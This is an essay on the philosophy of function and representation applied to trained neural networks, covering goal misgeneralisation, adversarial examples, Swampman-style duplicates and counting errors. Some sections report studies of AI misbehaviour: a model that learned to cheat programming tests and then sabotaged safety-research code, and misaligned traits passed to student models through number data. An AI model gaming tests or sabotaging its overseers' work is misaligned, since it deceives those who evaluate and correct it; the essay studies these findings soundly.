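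By Sober's test, training selected for getting the coin, because the software gave points for touching it. If the coin and its reward had been elsewhere, running right would often have earned nothing. But running right was how the agent got to the coin, so it was not a side effect either. CoinRun, like the frog, therefore involves several steps in one causal chain, and Millikan and Neander pick different steps.

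Millikan's and Neander's theories differ most clearly about the critic. The critic's consumer is the training procedure, which used its estimates to improve the choice of moves. That worked when a high estimate meant that reward was near. On Millikan's theory, a high estimate at a wall with no coin is therefore false. On Neander's theory, the critic's function is to respond to what it responded to in training, which was mainly the wall, so the same estimate is true. Similarly, Neander would say that an agent that runs past a coin has done what training selected it to do, while Millikan would say that it has failed to achieve what running right was for. Whether to call that failure a malfunction is a further question.

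A breeder's intentions settle what the zinnias are selected for, but it is harder to tell from the researchers' intentions what the network was selected for. The game's designers wanted agents to collect coins, but Langosco and colleagues kept every coin in one place during training to see whether an agent would learn something else.

In another of their experiments, the training history determines less about the function. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching an object that was both yellow and a line, so the rewards favoured neither property. Its preference for colour must come from the network's design and the way it learns. On Neander's theory, that is enough to make its detector a detector of yellow. Someone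 who wants the rewards alone to determine the function would have to leave open whether it is to detect yellow or to detect lines.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The same problem came up earlier in research on image recognition. Researchers can often make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. These altered images are called adversarial examples. An experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggested that training had favoured the network's sensitivity to such changes, which many had assumed was a meaningless quirk.

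In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. (2019) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, deer and ships. They altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for a different class chosen at random, and changed its label to match the mistake. To a person, the results looked like photographs with random labels. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network with normal training and about 10% for guessing.

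In a second version, the wrong label was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled a deer. A network that learned from the visible shapes would also call cats deer in the test and get nearly everything wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right. On a set of larger photographs, the network scored 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the second.

The slight alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to classify them. People can't see these patterns, but a network that uses them has a lower loss, so training favours using them. We therefore can't assume that a network that recognises cats was selected for recognising the features that people recognise cats by.

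Millikan and Neander would again describe the history differently. Suppose a state inside the network responds to one of these patterns and makes the output "cat" more likely, and someone alters a photograph of a ship so that it contains the pattern. For Neander, the state represents the pattern, so it is correct about the altered photograph. For Millikan, the state plausibly represents a cat, because the rest of the network used it successfully only when "cat" was the right answer. It would then be wrong about the photograph.

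In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, Cameron Buckner (2020) considers whether such patterns are real features of the world or artefacts of the way networks process images. Buckner compares them to lens flare in a photograph, which comes from the way light interacts with the lens, not from an object in the scene or a fault in the camera. Flare can mislead people, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was.

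If Buckner's comparison is right, it complicates Neander's answer more than Millikan's. Neander would have to say that the state represents a pattern that may be impossible to describe without mentioning how networks process images. That answer is coherent, but such a pattern is very different from the small, dark, moving things that she says the frog represents, which anyone can see.

Later work has narrowed the original claim. Preetum Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed altered images that fool one network but contain no patterns that another can learn from. So some adversarial examples exploit mere quirks, and the history of selection explains only the others. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the patterns are much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts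 of an image. They describe the patterns as shortcuts that suit one kind of training. This fits Buckner's suggestion quite well but doesn't refute the claim about function, because for a network's training to have selected for a pattern, the pattern need only have been useful in that training.

### The same behaviour under different instructions

In CoinRun, one behaviour earned reward, and the researchers later found out which of several goals it had served. Recent experiments on language models instead keep the rewarded behaviour the same and change the instructions that come with it.

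Tan and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, which would normally teach it both habits. But when they added an instruction to speak Spanish to each training example, they "inoculated" the model against that habit. Once they left the instruction out, the model answered in English, still in capitals.

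Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less to change. For a two-way choice between Spanish and English, the usual loss pushes up the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to Spanish. If p is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The two training histories therefore strengthened different things in the model, even though the answers were identical.

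Anthropic reported a more worrying case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early with a signal that everything had passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

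The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the instructions saying that this kind of cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Presumably, the original model had learned from its earlier training text that cheating goes with other misbehaviour, and the added line broke that connection.

This is nearly a practical version of Sober's test. If sabotage had been part of what earned the reward, removing most of it should have reduced the reward. It didn't, so there was selection for passing the tests by cheating and, at most, selection of the tendency to sabotage. That tendency resembles the redness of the balls. But a more general disposition, such as a readiness to misbehave, may have made cheating more likely in the original run. Training could then have strengthened that disposition *because*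 it led to cheating, and the disposition would have the function of producing cheating even though the sabotage was a side effect.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) report related evidence from training meant to improve the conduct of older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise other people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the situations were very different. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

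This comparison is less well controlled than the inoculation experiments, because the kinds of training differed both in what the model had to produce and in how they presented it. But it also shows that different training histories can lead to a good result on the same test and to different behaviour elsewhere.

These experiments mostly show that a network's history is richer than its rewards, not that its history leaves its function open. On the selected-effects theory, function depends on what training strengthened and why, not on the reward alone. What training strengthens depends in turn on the instructions, the rest of the data and what the model could already do. When two models are trained with different instructions and later behave differently, their histories differ, so they can have different functions under the theory.

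However, a richer history doesn't always single out one function. The inoculated model could be for cheating when someone permits it, for following instructions, or for passing tests by whatever means the instructions allow. If every training task came with the same permission, all three descriptions fit every reward the model received. Some of them may be steps in one causal chain, so the model can have all those functions. If they are real alternatives, choosing between them takes more evidence.

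### Evidence that could decide

One way to get such evidence is to retrain with something changed. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to train an agent that collected coins anywhere. These runs confirm that the original agent ignored coins because running right had always been enough to reach them.

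An agent trained on different data has a different history, and perhaps a different function, so it would be a mistake to attribute its function to the original agent. Comparing the two runs helps explain the first only by showing what made a difference there. It is best to change one thing at a time. Researchers could, for example, leave the coin at the wall but reward the agent for reaching the wall, whether or not it gets the coin. If the resulting agent is just like the original, then the coin itself contributed nothing to what the original learned, even though it triggered the reward.

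How much a rare exception matters depends on the training objective. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right can lose at most a thousandth of the average reward, so training that maximises the average hardly corrects it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises worst-case regret, where regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. An agent trained this way can't neglect the rare level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. So two agents could see the same levels and still be selected for different things.

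Tests on a finished network reveal what it responds to, which is most of what Neander's answer requires. Millikan's answer also requires knowing which past results of that response led training to keep it. The permeable wall test, for example, showed that Langosco's agent wasn't heading for the wall, but it didn't show why training had produced an agent like that.

Looking inside the network can help with both, as long as researchers do more than find correlations. In CoinRun training, a state that responded to coins and one that responded to walls would have been active in the same places. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that chance correlations between a model's internal activity and properties of the world become more numerous as models grow, so in a large model it is easier to find a state that seems to track almost anything. Researchers need to separate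 the candidates, as Langosco and colleagues did when they compared the critic's estimates for images with and without a coin. They can also edit the state and see how the output changes. With copies of the network saved at different stages of training, they can check whether a state grew stronger when it began to help, and whether it helped by tracking the coin or the wall.

When nothing in the training history separates two goals, people can still choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to compare the old levels with unlabelled images from the new ones. It produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then look at an example of each and pick the coin. After further training on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% before. The person's answer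 came from what people wanted, like the grandmother's choice of zinnias, and the further training gave the agent a new history in which getting the coin and running right had different results. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the original agent had been for getting coins.

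## Does history still matter once the weights are fixed?

The models in the inoculation experiments had different histories and also behaved differently. But on the selected-effects theory, even two networks with exactly the same weights can have different functions if they acquired those weights in different ways. Such networks compute the same probabilities for any text, so nobody could tell them apart by testing them.

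The philosopher Donald Davidson described the best-known case of this kind in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by pure chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it does not recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and does not mean anything by its words, because it never learned them. The selected-effects theory similarly implies that Swampman's organs have no functions. Its heart pumps as well as Davidson's did, but pumping is not the heart's function, because no earlier hearts explain why it is there. Many philosophers think this refutes the theory.

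### Swamp LLM and Lucky Pre-Training

Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt the case to language models. In their version, Swamp LLM, a model M₁ goes through ordinary pre-training and post-training. Another model, M₂, has no training, but its random starting weights happen to match M₁'s trained weights exactly.

They conclude that M₂'s states are not about anything in the world, because M₂ meets neither of their conditions. Its states carry no information about the world, since nothing in the world influenced them. The states also have no functions, since no training selected them, so nothing makes some of M₂'s answers successes and others failures. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this.

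The point about functions is the stronger of the two. Once people started using M₂, a state that responds to French would be active because somebody had typed in French, and it would carry information about the language of the text. But its states concerning Australia would still agree with the facts only by luck.

Some real networks have random weights that happen to work. The tiny networks that passed the guess-and-check tests got their weights by luck, as M₂ did, but the researchers kept them *because* they passed. M₂ would be in much the same position if somebody found that it answered questions well and kept it for that reason. A selected-effects theorist who doesn't require competition might then say that M₂ had acquired functions, although none of its weights had changed.

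In their other version, Lucky Pre-Training, M₂ goes through pre-training but not post-training, and happens to end up with the same weights as the fully trained M₁. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that M₂'s states have whatever functions pre-training can give them. States that post-training connected to the world in M₁ have no such connection in M₂.

Suppose that training for factual accuracy gave one of M₁'s states the function of tracking capital cities, and that pre-training alone could not have done so. Both models now output "Sydney is the capital of Australia." M₁'s state has failed to perform its function, but M₂'s has not, even though the two computations are numerically identical.

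### Must identical systems have identical functions?

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski traces the disagreement to two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process, such as evolution or training, made it good at something. It is structurally optimised if we can predict many of its features by assuming that it is good at something. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense. If we guessed that each of its organs does what would keep a human alive, we would nearly always be right.

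Demski thinks either sense could be the basis for a theory of meaning, but each has a drawback. Drifting gas particles must have spelled out "1+1=2" somewhere in the universe at some point. If structure is enough for meaning, this accidental equation means that one and one make two. A historical standard denies meaning to the equation, but also to Swampman's thoughts.

Demski could mostly accept that result, since Swampman depends on a miracle, and cites a similar reply from Papineau. The claim that water is H₂O has to fit only actual water, so imagining another liquid that behaves just like water does not refute it. Likewise, a theory of meaning has to fit only actual thinkers. Demski adds that Swampman's brain would soon begin to correct its thoughts against its surroundings, which would give them a history. This second reply would not apply to M₂ if its weights stayed fixed while people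 used it.

A reader's reply to the essay tries to avoid both problems. Swampman has one mechanism that produces internal states and another that uses them, while the gas has neither, so a theory could require those mechanisms without requiring a history. The reader admits that several mechanisms may use the same state, and that without a history of selection it is unclear which of them determines the state's meaning. Ahistorical theories also had trouble specifying standard conditions without appealing to history, purposes or statistics.

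The intuition that identical systems should be described identically has some practical support. If an engineer finds a change to the weights that stops M₁ from naming Sydney, the same change will work on M₂, and a customer has no reason to prefer either model. But identical things sometimes need different descriptions because of where they came from, as with a banknote and a perfect forgery of it. The dispute is about whether functions also depend on origin. Someone who wants functions mainly to explain how a network works will think they don't, since M₁ and M₂ work in the same way.

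This intuition also counts against the view that designers and users decide what a network is for, since two companies can want different things from identical copies. To fit the intuition fully, a theory would have to base a network's function only on its present organisation.

### Copied weights

In practice, networks with identical weights are nearly always copies. When a company loads a trained model onto a thousand servers, the copies have more history than M₂, even though nobody trains them separately. Each weight in a copy has its value because the original has that value, and the original has it because of training. If the training had gone differently, the copies would be different too.

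On Millikan's theory, functions normally pass from one thing to another through copying. A copied model inherits its functions from the original, much as a person's heart inherits its function from ancestors' hearts. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about photocopied text, which gets its meaning from the person who wrote the original.

Copying passes functions on but does not create them. A backup program copies every weight, useful or not, so a state with no function in the original has none in the backup. An imperfect copy can also pass functions on. Engineers often round a model's weights to save memory, and a state that survives the rounding still descends from the one training selected.

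### Forecasting errors from the training objective

If identical networks can differ in function, one possible reason to care about the difference is that knowing what a network was trained to do helps predict what it will do now. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic attempt to show this in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Using what they call the teleological approach, which draws on Marr's, they identified the problem language models were trained to solve and used it to predict where the models would go wrong.

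McCoy and colleagues expected that training language models to predict the next word of internet text would leave traces even in tasks that seem unrelated to prediction. They compare this to back pain in humans, which some biologists attribute to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

Their main forecast comes from Bayes' rule. When a model decodes a message, the probability of each possible answer is proportional to

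P(message | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the coded message, and the second is how probable the answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits a simple cipher, so the second factor should make no difference. But a network's estimate of the fit is rarely perfect. Suppose it rates the fit of the right word, "chanted", at 0.9 and the fit of "changed" at 0.1, and "changed" is 20 times as probable in that sentence. Multiplying the two factors gives relative scores of 0.9 for "chanted" and 2 for "changed", so the model writes "changed". These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake with a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons".

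McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was probable text and when the task was common. They expected the probability of the input to matter less often.

The preprint *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A person who can undo one shift can undo any other in the same way. In internet text, though, shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are by far the most common. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and puzzle forums use 13 to hide hints. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages with those three shifts, but less than 3% with any other. It also did better when the answer was an ordinary sentence (51% correct) than when it was an improbable string of words (13%).

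The models showed a similar pattern when counting the words in a list. Their accuracy often rose sharply at multiples of 10, which are especially common in text. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number was than with how large it was (0.84 versus 0.70, ignoring sign). In one example, it correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29.

The prediction about inputs was also correct. Input probability had little effect on most tasks, but a large effect when the models had to give the birthdays of public figures. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so its answer depends on that name having appeared in its training data.

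McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them. They also point out that objectives other than next-word prediction could have these effects. Any system that models text would probably favour probable sentences, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do better at common tasks.

This limits what the results can show about function. The forecast about ciphers relied on messages with a shift of 13 being common in the training text. A deflationist, who denies that the model is *for* predicting text or anything else, could have made the same forecast from the same fact.

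### Reasoning models and newer evidence

OpenAI's o1 was a useful test because the company had also used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1 did much better than earlier models but still showed some of the same tendencies. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

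The difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared in o1, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Even when o1 got rare tasks right, it sometimes used more text in its reasoning. It formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words with almost perfect accuracy, but used far more reasoning text for the second letters.

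McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation a system has undergone. This is sensible, but it makes the approach harder to test. Training in prediction could explain why o1 showed some sensitivity to probability, but if o1 had shown none, its training in reasoning could have explained that too. To make a sharper forecast, researchers would have to estimate in advance how much each stage contributes.

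Later models can solve ciphers with few of the errors the forecast predicted. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested models on seven-letter words with all 25 shifts. With simple step-by-step prompting, Llama 3.1 405B got 44% right, GPT-4o 80%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 98%. A model that failed on most rare shifts could not have scored 98%. However, the words were all common strings, so the test doesn't show whether improbable answers are still harder.

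Counting has improved much less. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items in sequences of increasing length. Half of the measured limits were at or below 50 items, and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 was nearly always right up to 317 items, then quickly became unreliable. For the 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, reasoning typically used 224 times as much text, but the median gain was zero.

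Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, as McCoy and colleagues would expect. But 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers beyond its limit were exactly 100 too low. McCoy and colleagues' account doesn't predict this pattern, because a bias toward common numbers alone would not keep producing the same error.

The objective also can't explain why models fail in different ways. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to count the same lists of 3 to 15 items. Two sizes of Qwen and one Gemma model often gave a nearby even number when the right answer was odd. One Qwen model counted every list of 10 common words correctly but only 5% of lists of 11. A Llama model usually undercounted, and an OLMo model's errors clustered around a few numbers in the middle of the range.

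All these models learned to predict text, so that alone can't explain their differences. The differences must come from something else, perhaps the rest of their training or how they divide text into pieces. A fuller training history might explain them, but no one has yet shown that it could have forecast them.

### What the weights leave out

A critic can accept all the successful forecasts and still deny that history matters now. Once we know a network's weights and its input, its history tells us nothing more about its output:

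P(output | input, weights, history) = P(output | input, weights).

A duplicate of GPT-4 that came about by chance would decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places and fail on one that shifts each letter by 12, just as GPT-4 did, even though no puzzle forum had influenced its weights.

The critic is right about this, but nobody can identify a model's errors just by inspecting its billions of weights, and it isn't obvious which tests to run. Few people would think to check whether a model decodes likely sentences better than unlikely ones unless they had thought about its training. Doctors ask about a patient's past for a similar reason, although the patient's prospects depend on their present condition. The forecasts therefore show that history is good evidence about a network, but not that a network's function depends on its history.

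Looking inside a network can also reveal things we would not expect from its history. When the models in Ait Hou and colleagues' experiment answered wrongly, a simple probe could still recover the true number of items from their internal activity in 85% to 96% of cases.

The weights leave out why they have the values they do, and this matters for predictions about other networks. If developers repeat GPT-4's training with many more messages encoded with a shift of 12, they can expect a model that decodes them better. They couldn't predict anything about the next model from how the chance duplicate arose. This use of history is closer to what selected-effects theorists want, since they use history to explain why things exist. But the prediction again needs only causes, which a deflationist also accepts.

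### Which part of a long history counts

A released chatbot has usually been through pre-training, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Some models also learn by distillation, which trains them to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. Others come from merging the weights of several trained models. If training determines function, these stages may imply conflicting functions for the same part of the model.

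McCoy and colleagues concentrated on pre-training because it makes up most of a model's training. The recent-selection rule, by which the human appendix is no longer for digesting cellulose, suggests giving more weight to the later stages, however short. Our four-legged ancestors may explain why our backs hurt, but nobody thinks our spines are now for walking on four legs. Similarly, the part of a model's history that predicts an error need not be the part that makes it an error. Pre-training may explain why GPT-4 answered 30 when there were 29 letters, while later training to give helpful answers may be what made 29 the answer it was supposed to give.

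Some of the earlier functions may remain. Answers with poor grammar are unlikely to receive a high reward, so reinforcement learning continues to favour states that help to produce grammatical text. But pre-training may have produced a state that helps to predict the cookie notices on web pages. If that state does not improve a chatbot's answers, and survives only because later training never disturbed it, then it is vestigial, much like the appendix.

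"Recent" is harder to define once training has stopped. If we measure it in years, a model that runs unchanged for long enough will lose all its functions while working exactly as before. It would be better to count training updates, or to adopt Schwartz's proposal that a trait can keep its function through a period without variation as long as its effect is still useful. The proposal suits fixed weights well, but a network has no survival or reproduction of its own for the effect to serve. "Useful" presumably means useful to the people who run the network, so their purposes help determine which functions last.

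Merging models creates another difficulty. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, averaging them gives 0.4, a value that neither training run selected. A circuit that both models inherited from the same base model can keep its function if it survives the merge. A circuit that appears only in the merged model has no selected-effect function until somebody trains that model further or keeps the model because of what the circuit does.

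It also matters whether later training builds new states or puts existing ones to new use. Ait Hou and colleagues provide some evidence on this from counting tasks. Qwen's base models already did better with even numbers than with odd ones, and the gap was larger in the instruction-tuned versions, so later training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency. OLMo's wrong answers changed more. The base model tended to give small numbers, training on preferred answers moved its errors towards the middle of the range, and the final version's errors clustered there most clearly. However, these comparisons are of behaviour, so they don't show whether the same circuits were responsible before and after later training.

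### A trait that spreads through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to train. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output in the wrong format and trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, though the training data contained only numbers. The researchers call this "subliminal learning".

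More worrying traits spread the same way. One teacher had learned to write insecure code, which made it express harmful views on many other subjects. Its student learned only from number sequences, and the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

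The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and the student had started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose the teacher has taken one small training step, and a student with the same starting weights takes a small step towards imitating it on any data. Except in rare cases, the student's weights will move at least partly in the direction of the teacher's step, and they will never move against it.

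A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output on a number task is w₁, and its tendency to name owls is w₁ + w₂. The teacher and the student both start with both weights at 0. Training the teacher to name owls raises each of its weights by 0.1, so its tendency to name owls rises by 0.2. The student then learns to match the teacher on the number task alone, which raises its w₁ to 0.1 and so raises its tendency to name owls by 0.1. If the student had instead started with w₁ at 0.3, matching the teacher's numbers would have lowered w₁ by 0.2 and made the student less inclined to name owls.

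Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is much more fragile than this suggests. LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving its original weights alone and adding a correction, whose complexity engineers limit by choosing its "rank". When Nief and colleagues tried to pass on a preference for wolves to a Qwen model, it named wolves 50.4% of the time at rank 32, but only 10.3% at rank 512, close to the 8.9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights. Even at rank 32, the rate fell to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen", that had accompanied the training examples.

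These experiments used small open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the models that Cloud and colleagues mainly studied. LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Their theorem doesn't resolve the question, because it covers only a single small step and doesn't establish how large the effect will be after many.

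Nief and colleagues' results also bear on whether later training builds new states. At ranks below 64, the strongest direction in the correction reproduced most of the effect by itself. For cats and eagles, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the instruction also recovered most of the effect. So the fine-tuning seems to have added a fairly simple signal, which the existing network turned into a preference, rather than building a new mechanism for talking about cats.

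In the terms of Sober's toy, there was selection *of* the student's preference for owls but selection *for* matching numbers. The student's answers about animals had no influence on its training, so naming owls is not one of its selected-effect functions, just as being red was not why the balls reached the bottom. The state behind the preference may still have a function. Nief and colleagues suggest that the student reproduces the teacher's numbers *by* encoding the teacher's bias. If so, training favoured the bias because it helped the student match the numbers, and the bias's function is to produce them.

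The student might also inherit a function from its teacher, as a copied file does. In the main owl experiment, the teacher had no such function to pass on, because its preference for owls came from an instruction, not its weights. But Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers trained to name a particular animal. In a teacher trained to name owls, naming owls had a selected-effect function, and the student names owls because the teacher did. On Garson's theory, the student's own training still gives its preference no such function. Millikan's theory might allow the student to inherit one, if learning from the teacher's numbers counts as copying the teacher's preference. It is doubtful that this is copying in the sense Millikan requires, because a copied file preserves the weights that training selected, while the student learned its preference from data that never mentioned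 owls.

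## When an error counts as a malfunction

When GPT-4 answered 30 for a list of 29 letters, it made an error by the ordinary standard for counting. The error was a malfunction only if GPT-4 had the function of counting correctly and failed because of a defect in itself, not because of the question or the person asking. Theories of function disagree about the first condition, so they disagree about malfunctions too. But some of that disagreement disappears once we separate the different ways an output can be bad.

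### Five kinds of failure

Suppose a post office trains a network to read handwritten, all-digit postcodes from photographs of envelopes. Clerks label the training photographs, and the loss measures the difference between the network's reading and the clerk's.

Perhaps the clerks took every 1 with a long upstroke for a 7, and the network learned to do the same. Training selected the network for agreeing with the clerks, and it does agree with them, so on the selected-effects theory it isn't malfunctioning. A causal-role theorist who wants to explain how it matches the clerks' labels will also find that every part plays its role. On the intention-based view the network is failing, because the post office wanted correct readings. But it fails in the way a badly designed pen fails, and people don't usually call such a pen broken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* seems to use "malfunction"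 more broadly, to include design faults, when it lists fabricated information under that heading.

The error might instead occur because rain has smeared the ink, when all the envelopes in the training photographs were dry. The network then fails to do what training selected it for, but only because the conditions are not Normal in Millikan's historical sense. Every new envelope differs from the training photographs in some way, but a difference excuses the error only if the network's past successes depended on what has changed. They depended on crisp ink, but presumably not on the picture on the stamp. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin has the same excuse, because its past successes depended on the coin being at the end of the level. On the intention-based view, smeared ink reveals a design fault if the post office planned to use the network in all weather. On the causal-role view,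 we can't say whether the network has malfunctioned until someone specifies which conditions are normal.

A memory fault may have changed a weight in one copy of the network. Computers often store a weight as 32 ones and zeros, and flipping one of them can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the copy can no longer read digits, it is malfunctioning on both the selected-effects and the intention-based views. On Cummins's original theory it isn't, because the damaged part has lost its function along with its capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers avoid this result by treating abnormal functioning as statistically unusual. That works if the fault affects one copy in a thousand, but if a bad update corrupted 900 of the thousand, the 100 sound copies would count as abnormal.

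A capacity that training never produced is harder to classify. Suppose the photographs were too blurred to show the difference between a 3 and an 8, so the network just guesses between them. On Garson's theory, no part of the network has the function of telling them apart, because no part ever did so and lasted as a result. The answer might be different on Millikan's account of derived functions. If the training procedure has the function of producing networks that match the clerks' labels, this network may have the derived function of reading 3s even though it can't, just as a chameleon's new pattern is for hiding it even if the colour is wrong. For the post office, the network's inability to tell the digits apart is another design fault. On a causal-role theory, there is no capacity to explain, so no part has failed to play its role in one.

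Finally, a teacher might use the network to mark arithmetic homework, where it reads minus signs as 1s because no postcode contains a minus sign. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) point out in *On malfunctioning software* that a telephone that works badly as a doorstop isn't a malfunctioning doorstop, because it isn't a doorstop. On Williams's broad definition, the teacher's use may be enough to give the network the function of marking homework, but even then nothing in the network has broken.

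### Misrepresentation without malfunction

The network can misread a smeared digit without being defective, and animals make mistakes of this kind too. According to a passage in Neander's 1995 paper *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* that Floridi and colleagues quote, a part malfunctions when it is unable to do what selection favoured it for. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet can still respond to small, dark, moving things and catch flies, so its detector is not malfunctioning, whatever the detector's signal means.

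So on Millikan's theory, the frog misrepresents the pellet without malfunctioning. On Neander's own theory, the frog's signal is true, but misrepresentation without malfunction is possible in other cases, such as colour-contrast illusions. A grey patch can look reddish against a green background. If this happens because the patch triggers the visual state that is supposed to respond to red, that state misrepresents the patch, although nothing is wrong with the person's eyes or brain.

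A network can also malfunction without misrepresenting anything. If damage makes one copy of the postcode network classify every digit as a 7, that copy is malfunctioning even when it classifies a 7 correctly.

Neander also says that whether a part is defective depends on its function at the lowest level of description that applies to it. For the antelopes' altered haemoglobin, that function is taking up oxygen, not reaching higher ground, so a broken leg that stops an antelope climbing doesn't make its haemoglobin defective. Similarly, if someone disabled the attention head that uses Gao and colleagues' "quote type classifier", the model would close quotations wrongly, but the classifier would not be malfunctioning.

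The essay *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* considers an image classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. We can call this misrepresentation only because we have a standard for what the classifier should do. On Millikan's theory, training could provide that standard. The classifier would then be wrong about the raccoon, and every properly working copy would make the same mistake. Toribio uses the term "mindless misrepresentation" for errors made by a system that is not malfunctioning but cannot be held responsible either, as opposed to "cognitive error", a fuller kind of mistake.

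### Why an error rate is not enough

As the sperm example showed, a high failure rate doesn't prove that something is malfunctioning or that it lacks the function. A state in a network could likewise have the function of tracking something it usually gets wrong, if training kept it because of the times it was right.

Error rates are informative when there is something to compare them with. Floridi and colleagues say that a thing "dysfunctions" if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than people can justifiably expect of things of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of the same model miss just as often. But a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is dysfunctional even if it usually starts the car, because a normal one fails less often. The comparison has to be with sound examples, since a broken dart gun may do no worse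 than other broken ones.

Suppose the post office runs a thousand copies of its network, and each misreads 2% of digits. None of them is dysfunctional by this definition. A copy that misread 4% would be dysfunctional, even though it would still be right 96% of the time. The post office could detect the damage without measuring error rates, because sound copies should read the same photograph the same way, and engineers can compare the stored weights. A difference in output is weaker evidence of damage in chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random. Two sound copies can answer the same question differently, and one of them may be wrong.

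### Davies's objection

The selected-effects account of damage assumes that a corrupted copy still has its function. In 2000 the philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argued that the theory can't support this assumption because it doesn't allow for malfunction at all. Floridi and colleagues observe that his argument applies a familiar criticism of causal-role functions to the historical theory.

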